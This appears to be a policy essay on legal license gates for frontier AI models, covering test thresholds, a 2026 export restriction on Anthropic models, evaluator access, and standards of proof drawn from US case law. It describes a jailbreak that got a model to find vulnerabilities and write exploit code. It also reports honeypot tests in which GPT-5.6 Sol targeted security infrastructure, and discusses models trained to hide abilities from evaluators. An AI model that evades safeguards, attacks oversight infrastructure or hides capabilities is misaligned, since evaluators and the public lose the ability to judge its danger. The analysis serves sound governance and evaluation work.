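Anthropic still has a threshold for AI research, and it has been hard to apply. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

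Later estimates came steadily closer to the threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the one for Haiku 5.5. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

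The answer depends on details that a statute would have to settle:

- **The models to count.** METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, higher than the Haiku figure because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.
- **The earlier period to compare with.** METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.
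- **The cause.** METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the threshold counts only that part, an estimate of 1.9 times falls to about 1.7.

In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into the company's speed. A regulator that had to rely on such answers once benchmarks stopped being informative would be asking employees to decide whether their employer needed a license.

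### Ways to keep a gate current

A legislature has several ways to update a gate, and each would leave developers less certain about the law.

| Remedy | What it keeps current | What developers could no longer count on |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set by regulation | The threshold | The same limit at the start and end of a training run |
| Licensed verifiers who update their methods | The tests | The same test as a competitor |
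| Expiry dates | Everything, but only at fixed intervals | Keeping a license for a product that hasn't changed |
| Retesting after modification | The match between license and model | Knowing which updates need approval |

A regulation is easier to change than a statute, but that doesn't help much if each change takes two years. A legislature could divide the rule by how quickly each part goes out of date. The statute would define the harm, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, which will make as much sense in ten years as it does now. A regulation would set the level of ability, and the agency would keep a list of approved tests that it could revise after a short notice period. Ninety days' notice would give developers some time to plan, although capability could grow by about two-thirds in that time if it doubled every four months.

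Verifiers like those in the FRONTIER Act could replace a saturated test without waiting for the agency. Requiring every verifier to run a common set of tests and explain any additions could limit the differences between them. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation program, a body that audits the auditors, and standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor.

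How long a license should last depends on how much later improvement the original test allowed for. Under the earlier limit of 10 percent for the hospital attack, with a safety margin of three, a model must fail 89 attempts in a row to pass. If better harnesses would double a cleared model's success rate in a year, a one-year license needs a margin of six, or 179 failures in a row. Regulators could offer a longer license in return for more testing. Expiry works poorly for published weights because copies stay in use after the license lapses. The first test would therefore have to allow for many years of improvement.

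A retesting rule has to define which changes require a new test. The American AI Security Act uses the phrase "substantially modified", which leaves room for dispute. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same perfect record on Zero Energy as GPT-6 Astra, but its median run cost 61 percent less, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether making an attack cheaper is a substantial modification. A broad definition could delay an update that fixes a dangerous flaw. One compromise would let developers install urgent safety fixes immediately and test them afterward. Other changes would go through a quick automated check, followed by a full evaluation only if the scores changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix of continuous monitoring, reviews after major changes and slower periodic assessments.

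The law also needs a default for periods when a test has saturated and nobody has finished its replacement. For METR's time horizon, more than six months passed between the warning in May and the new tasks in November. If the law treated every new model as below the threshold then, developers could release their most capable models without a working test. If it treated them as above the threshold, some harmless models would be delayed, but developers would have a reason to pay for harder tests. Esposito and Zhang expect companies that make tests to spend too little on them otherwise, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

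## Whether anyone else can check a test result

A developer that loses its license over a test, or a hospital that doubts a model's clearance, will want someone else to repeat the test. A second team would need the same version of the model, the same tasks and harness, and the same safeguards switched on or off. It would also need to make enough attempts, because honest evaluators can reach different results by chance. Suppose the law bars any model that succeeds at least twice in twenty attempts, as in the earlier example. Two teams testing a model with a true success rate of 20 percent would reach opposite verdicts about 13 percent of the time. If each team made 200 attempts and the law barred models with at least 20 successes, they would disagree less than once in a thousand times. They would still disagree about half the time if the model's true success rate was exactly at the limit.

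In June 2026, the US government restricted two models because of a finding that outsiders had little chance to check.

### The June 2026 export license requirement

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking).

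Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it.

Officials spent hours the next day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. That afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'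 nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to act through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

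On June 30 Anthropic added that it had tested less capable models on the problems from Amazon's report. It said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

Anthropic still changed the safeguards. It trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

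The Commerce Department lifted the requirement in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it withdrew the remaining controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick's account of what Anthropic had agreed to do:

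- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms don't include a test that either model had to pass.

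### Disputed and undisclosed facts

Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened before the order. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although a source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that officials did not object. An administration official said Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Fortune (2026) reports White House adviser David Sacks as saying that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Another source said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat.

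They also disagree about how serious the bypass was. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Digital Today reports that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

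Anthropic's comparison with weaker models should be easy to check. Anyone with Amazon's prompts and the code it used could give them to Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7 and compare the results. If the comparison holds up, Amazon's examples gave attackers little that they couldn't already get. But it doesn't show how much more attackers could get from the technique. To find out, evaluators would have to use the same bypass on a target that Mythos 5 could break into and weaker models could not. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a trial.

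Reports of the letter also differ. News Times, which carried Bloomberg's account, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which drew on Reuters, says he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would get the models. Both could be accurate if the letter included a legal ground but not the technical evidence for it.

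Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for that evidence in a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked which evaluations the department had relied on, who had run them, and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked what standard of evidence the department had applied and what would persuade it to restore access. A developer would need much the same information to prepare an appeal.

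The decision to lift the restrictions was no easier to assess. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick's announcement cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" but didn't give its results.

The case has limited bearing on license gates because the reported trigger was a safeguard failure, and neither model had failed a capability test. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous without safeguards, and Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The episode therefore doesn't help estimate how often capability tests are wrong, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a finding they can't repeat. That was true even though the finding was a successful bypass, which is easier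 to confirm than the absence of an ability.

### CAISI and the release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led it to restrict the model.

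Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but that the results apparently had little influence on the decision. The article adds that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The description of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in a favorable one.

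CAISI is a small office. Transformer reports that it has about $15 million in funding this year, and that AISI, its British counterpart, has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may have left its findings out. Neither federal agencies nor developers have a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

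AISI could have given a second opinion in June, since it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting access for foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

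CAISI appears to have had a larger part in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer during the limited preview that OpenAI began on June 26. The model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity were among the reasons for the scrutiny, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration then cleared a wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI launched the model on July 9.

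This was closer to a license gate based on test results, because officials were concerned about what the model could do and tested it before agreeing to the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His comments count in CAISI's favor, though his company had just received permission to launch. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the tests uncovered a danger that the changes then fixed.

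Other developers learned little about where the threshold was. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. A developer can't test its own model against "Mythos level" unless someone specifies which tasks and scores define that level.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate, voluntary review. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

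Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The order's explicit statement that it does not authorize mandatory licenses, preclearance or permits applies only to its section on testing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, under export control law, to impose its license requirement on Anthropic. That requirement was legally compatible with the order, even if a developer that had read the order wouldn't have expected it.

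Because the review is voluntary, it could miss models whose developers decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it could also fail if the government defines covered models too narrowly or if 30 days is too short to identify the risks. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone build a biological weapon would not by itself qualify a model for review.

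A developer would find it hard to contest the NSA's decision. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model was over the threshold without seeing the tasks or the score. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Developers can currently decline the review, so these limits would matter much more if Congress passed the American AI Security Act and the NSA used the same classified tests to decide what a developer must do before release.

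### The NSA's double role and the case for secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside body qualified to catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and already work with the agencies involved. The agencies would still make the final decision.

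These centers would be independent of developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would be less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already funds them through contracts and would choose them under this proposal. They might still catch technical errors, but they could be reluctant to say that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place.

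Supporters of classified tests have good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Once a task is public, developers can train their models on it, and a model may just remember the solution. Realistic cyber tasks might also contain unpatched software flaws or reveal which attack methods the NSA knows about. Another government could use a precise public threshold to judge how capable a stolen model was.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Glazunov and Brand could find and remove the accidental flaw that had inflated scores on Meta's memory corruption tests because they had the test programs. If the tests had been classified, only people with clearance could have found the flaw, and perhaps only the people who had made it.

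Most arguments for secrecy apply to the tasks themselves, so the government could still publish the ability it tested, the number of tasks and attempts, the evaluators' token budget and the margin of error. ARC Prize already publishes scores and rules for games it keeps private. If even the score is sensitive, officials could give it to the developer's cleared staff, along with a record of what the model did. A second cleared team could then repeat the test on new tasks of the same kind to check whether the result depended on one faulty task.

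This would leave the public relying on people it can't question. That is easier to accept when a test result triggers extra security requirements than when it serves as a license gate that determines which products people can use.

### Three levels of access

Even a fully public test is hard to repeat without proper access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, each combining access to the model with information about how the developer built and tested it.

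| Level | What evaluators get | What they can conclude | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, and minimal information | That the model has an ability or weakness that appears in its answers, but not with much confidence that others are absent | Minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internal data and substantial information | More about what the model can do with good elicitation, and where its vulnerabilities lie | Models with significant jumps in capability |
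| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate estimate of its risk | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The internal data at AL2 can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-line answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. An evaluator who already knows the answer and can read the probabilities could calculate the 1-in-1,000 rate directly. This works for short answers that the model gives without reasoning first, so it would help much more with question sets than with a 32-step network attack.

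At AL3 the evaluators can train the model further, as someone who stole the weights could. They can also examine its internals for signs that it is holding back an ability. A clean result at this level is therefore much better evidence than one at AL1, though it still covers only the methods the evaluators tried.

Under this scheme, a license gate would require AL3 access because a model's release would depend on the test results. Charnock and colleagues match AL2 to the current state of the art and describe AL3 as more innovative. A legislature that created such a gate would therefore have to require deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. New York's state testing center doesn't even have AL1 access to unreleased models.

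Outside evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR typically needs longer than that to measure a single time horizon. Charnock and colleagues put assessments of more than 20 business days at the long end of the range.

If a dispute reaches court a year later, evaluators will also need the version of the model that was originally tested. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using a model after newer versions replace it. Evaluators should also keep access to the original safeguards. Anyone who tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 in July would have faced the new classifier and learned almost nothing about whether Amazon had been right in June. A law could require developers to preserve the tested model, its safeguards and its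 harness until the time for an appeal has passed.

Developers can reasonably object that deeper access creates risks. An evaluator could leak a developer's methods, carry knowledge from one company to a competitor, or plan a real attack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. For example, evaluators could work through an interface that lets them analyze the model without copying its weights, or read sensitive documents in a supervised room. But some technical tools for protecting secrets still work poorly on very large models, and the safeguards take up staff time that the developer may need elsewhere.

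### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator with full access may still have a reason to please the developer. Companies often pay for outside assessments, and an evaluator that reports an unwelcome result may lose the next contract. It can make such a result less likely by running fewer attempts, or by accepting the developer's harness without looking for a better one, and still report accurately what it did.

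Unpaid evaluators can face a similar pressure, because a developer that grants access voluntarily can withhold it next time. Even government testers may come to depend on the companies. In its June 30 post, Anthropic promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and help from its own staff. CAISI has a small budget, so it could probably run better tests with that help. But CAISI would find it awkward to refuse a license to a company that supplied much of its computing power.

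Defenders of paid evaluation reply that independence rules can manage the conflict of interest. A regulator could collect fees from all developers, choose the evaluator for each model and pay it from the common fund. The law could forbid developers from editing or suppressing the findings and require evaluators to disclose every run, including abandoned ones. The FRONTIER Act would impose one such rule by requiring verifiers to report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously, but it would let developers choose and hire their own verifiers, which leaves the main incentive in place.

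The regulator could also repeat some tests to catch careless evaluators. If it retested one cleared model in ten at random, an evaluator that had carelessly cleared ten models would have a 65 percent chance of facing at least one retest, while one that had carelessly cleared three would have a 27 percent chance. Few companies build frontier models, so the second case may be more typical. The regulator would therefore do better to retest half of all cleared models, which would raise the 27 percent chance to 88 percent.

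Rules about developers' money don't protect an evaluator from political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began leading CAISI. Transformer reports that some people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline the office.

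A legislature could also require two evaluations of any model close to the threshold, one by a government office and one by an evaluator paid from the common fund. If both tested the same preserved model and reached the same result, developers and critics would find it harder to blame the result on either evaluator's interests. If their results differed, the records of their runs would show whether the cause was luck, a better harness or a different interpretation of the threshold.

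## What standard of proof a regulator could use

Officials need two rules for deciding about a model on incomplete evidence. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be before officials may act. Suppose a model completes the attack on the imitation hospital network once in twenty attempts, and experts disagree about whether it could do the same to a real hospital. The developer can release the model if the government has the burden of proof, but not if the developer has it. The standard of proof determines how much more evidence either side would need to change that outcome.

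A regulator can set the same threshold whichever side bears the burden of proof. Requiring a developer to show a 95 percent chance that its model is safe sets the same threshold as requiring the government to show a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The burden still matters in practice, because the side that bears it must gather the evidence, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

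### Dangerous, safe or not ruled out

A law could restrict models under any of these rules:

| Rule | What happens when the evidence is unclear | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The government must show that the model is dangerous | The developer can release it | A dangerous model goes on sale before anyone can prove the danger |
| The developer must show that the model is safe | The developer has to wait | A harmless model stays off the market, perhaps for good |
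| Restrictions begin when nobody can rule the danger out | The restrictions apply | Nearly every advanced model faces them |

"Cannot rule it out" is already a working rule at AI companies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, applied it to GPT-6 Astra about four weeks before the model's release. After a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its precautions to what its models can do. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

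- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring all its agentic work for risky actions. A legal trigger would impose similar duties.

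OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on August 18. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation firm on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

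The firm finding came 25 days after the tentative one. If OpenAI had required proof before taking any precautions, its staff would have spent those days training and testing the model under the old controls.

The September designation might have been harder for a regulator to defend than for OpenAI. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the examples OpenAI published came from browsers and an operating system. OpenAI had no reason to dispute its own finding, but a developer fighting a government order would ask how many systems are enough to meet the threshold.

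OpenAI released Astra despite its designation. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. By then the question was whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had to show that they were, but it also judged the evidence. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In honeypot tests based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. A regulator would want to know how many honeypot tests OpenAI ran, because finding no such behavior in only a few tests would be weak evidence.

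OpenAI attached no probability to "cannot rule out". Read literally, the phrase would cover almost any advanced model, because Barnett and Thiergart's argument implies that nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI must have meant something narrower, since it had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower High level. A statute that used the phrase would need to specify how large a chance of danger is enough.

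### An illustrative calculation

The right figure depends on how much harm each mistake would cause. This example uses invented numbers to show the method.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs society 20 times as much as blocking a safe one. If the probability that a model is dangerous is *q*, the expected cost of release is 20*q* and the expected cost of blocking is 1 − *q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Above that, the regulator should block the model. If a wrongful release costs *R* times as much as a wrongful block, the general formula for the limit is

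1/(1 + *R*)

Now suppose a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. The probability that a cleared model is dangerous is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

Here *p* is the probability of danger before the test (the prior), *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and *c* is the share of safe models that it clears. The top of the fraction is the share of all models that are dangerous but cleared, and the bottom is the share of all models that are cleared. For a flagged model, the probability of danger is *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

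| Prior | Test result | Probability of danger afterward | Decision at a limit of 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cleared | 2.4% | Release |
| 10% | Flagged | 47% | Block |
| 50% | Cleared | 18% | Block |
| 50% | Cleared by two independent tests | 4.7% | Release, barely |
| 50% | Cleared by two tests with the same blind spots | 18% | Block |

A clean test result justifies release if one model in ten is dangerous, but not if half are. With these figures, a single test can change the decision only if the prior probability that a model is dangerous is between about 0.6 and 18 percent. A regulator would consider even a flagged model safe enough to release below that range, and even a cleared one too risky above it. A clean result can therefore stop being enough to justify release as dangerous capabilities become more common.

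A second test helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. In the table, the independent test misses 20 percent of the dangerous models that got past the first one. If it missed 60 percent of them because both teams used a similar harness, the probability would fall only from 18 to about 13 percent.

The calculation also shows why "more likely than not", the usual standard in American civil cases, is a poor fit for this decision. That standard sets the limit at 50 percent, which would be right if both mistakes were equally harmful. It would allow the flagged model to go on sale despite its 47 percent chance of being dangerous.

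### Where the numbers could come from

A regulator could start with training compute to set its prior estimate of a model's risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, suggests that courts and regulators could use compute as an indicator of risk even where no statute sets a threshold. For example, a court might consider it when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen harm. The article cautions that a model's average error on text changes much more smoothly with compute than its real-world capabilities do. It also cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a regulator would need to update a compute-based prior regularly.

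A regulator can't use training compute to estimate the probability that a model is dangerous without knowing how many models of that size turned out to be dangerous. There are few frontier models, so any estimate based on that count is imprecise. If one of the last ten comparable models was dangerous, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.3 to 44 percent. In the example, a clean evaluation result would justify release if the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, but not if it were at the top.

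To estimate how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers could train several models to have a known ability and hide it, then give them to evaluators who don't know which ones they are. If the evaluators caught eight out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate would be 44 to 97 percent. If a model had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before the test, its chance after being cleared would be more than 6 percent at the low end of that interval and about 0.3 percent at the high end. Only the lower risk would justify release. Models trained to hide an ability may also be easier or harder to catch than models that hide one for other reasons. Reports of incidents in real use could eventually provide a check on the estimate.

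Nobody can measure in the same way how many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful block, because that ratio depends on how a society compares deaths with delayed products. At a prior of 10 percent, the clean result in the example justifies release only if a wrongful release is less than about 40 times as bad as a wrongful block. Someone who thought it was 100 times as bad would block the same model on the same evidence. Ziosi and colleagues list risk acceptance and the decision to deploy a model among the areas where frontier AI still poses open problems. A legislature could set the ratio itself, or at least decide who sets it, so that an agency doesn't choose a new one for each developer.

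The ratio also depends on the remedy. Suppose extra security for the weights costs a tenth as much as a block and would prevent half the harm from a dangerous model. The loss from wrongly requiring it would be 0.1 and the loss from wrongly omitting it would be 10, so the requirement would be justified whenever the probability of danger exceeded about 1 percent. The model with a 10 percent prior, which still had a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous after passing the test, should therefore go on sale with the extra security. A regulator that applied one standard of proof to every restriction would either wrongly block this model or wrongly omit the security.

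### What American courts have asked of agencies

American courts have long reviewed agencies that acted before the science was settled. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to phase down the lead in gasoline over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers of lead additives argued that this wording required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm.

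The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected both arguments in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). It reasoned that danger combines probability with severity, so a small chance of a great harm can count as danger, as can a larger chance of a smaller harm. The limit in the worked example follows the same reasoning, since it falls as the harm from a wrongful release rises. The court added that judges "will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when an expert agency acts on uncertain evidence under a precautionary statute. The agency could draw on trends, theoretical projections and preliminary data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

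Proof was hard to get in *Ethyl* for reasons similar to those in AI. People absorb lead from food, paint and air, so scientists couldn't isolate the effect of lead from gasoline. They couldn't find an unexposed population for comparison, and poisoning volunteers would have been unethical. Researchers who study biological weapons can't run the decisive experiment either.

The court also let the EPA count lead from all sources together. In the court's example, gasoline alone might raise the lead in a person's blood to 30 micrograms per 100 grams, which would be harmless, but another 30 from food would bring the total to a dangerous 60. If the statute allowed it, an AI regulator could similarly respond to a developer that says its model adds little to what attackers can already download by assessing the combined danger of the available models.

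But *Ethyl* is a fragile precedent. A three-judge panel of the same court first struck the rules down, and the full court then upheld them by only five votes to four. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) remarked on how close the vote was and how deeply the judges disagreed. The majority also deferred heavily to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves. Congress would therefore be wise to state in an AI law that a significant risk is enough, rather than rely on courts to read a vaguer phrase that way.

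Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court examined a standard much like "cannot rule it out". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit on benzene exposure from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies showed that benzene caused leukemia at high exposures, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was thin. OSHA relied on a general policy that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

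In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had the burden of showing that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk. The agency had instead made industry prove that a safe level existed, which nobody could do. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it carries less authority than the decision to strike down the limit.

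OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, which is much easier than showing that most workers would fall ill. Stevens wrote that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, and contrasted it with a one-in-a-billion chance. An AI statute could use the same structure. If it defined a significant risk as at least a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous, the government would have to show only that the chance was probably that high. The flagged model, with a 47 percent chance of being dangerous, would easily qualify, even though it is more likely safe than dangerous.

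Stevens also wrote that OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Congress can move the burden of proof to industry, as it had done in some laws on toxic substances, but it has to do so in the statute. Ordinarily, the side proposing a rule or order has the burden. A developer applying for a license would arguably be the proposing side, whereas an agency that wanted to withdraw a model from sale would have to make its own case.

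OSHA had required studies that found no harm to meet higher methodological standards than studies that found harm, because studies of workers' health can easily miss an effect. Evaluations can also miss a dangerous capability, so evaluators have reason to trust a model's success more than its failure. Stevens mentioned OSHA's policy in a footnote, but he ruled against the agency because it had refused to ask how large the risk was. An agency that set a higher standard for tests that find no dangerous capability, but still estimated the remaining risk, would be on firmer legal ground.

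### How closely a court would look

Even if the agency chooses a good standard, a court can overturn its decision if the agency explains it badly. Courts review many agency decisions by asking whether they were arbitrary or capricious, and the FRONTIER Act would apply that test to final orders against a model. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit described the test as highly deferential. Judges presume that the agency acted properly, may not substitute their own judgment, and must uphold a decision that has a rational basis. But they also have to study the evidence closely enough to see what the agency relied on, what it discarded and which choices it had. The court thought judges should work harder to understand the evidence in more technical cases.

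The court also distinguished facts from assessments of risk. An agency must support factual findings with evidence and give adequate reasons for predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. It could report as a fact that a model took over the imitation hospital network. But if it also presented as a test result that criminals would use the model against real hospitals, it would invite a legal challenge, because that is a prediction.

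In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside a federal agency's decision as arbitrary. The agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the seat belts would do much good, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. A regulator that banned a model without considering restricted access, or cleared one without considering extra security, could lose in court for the same reason.

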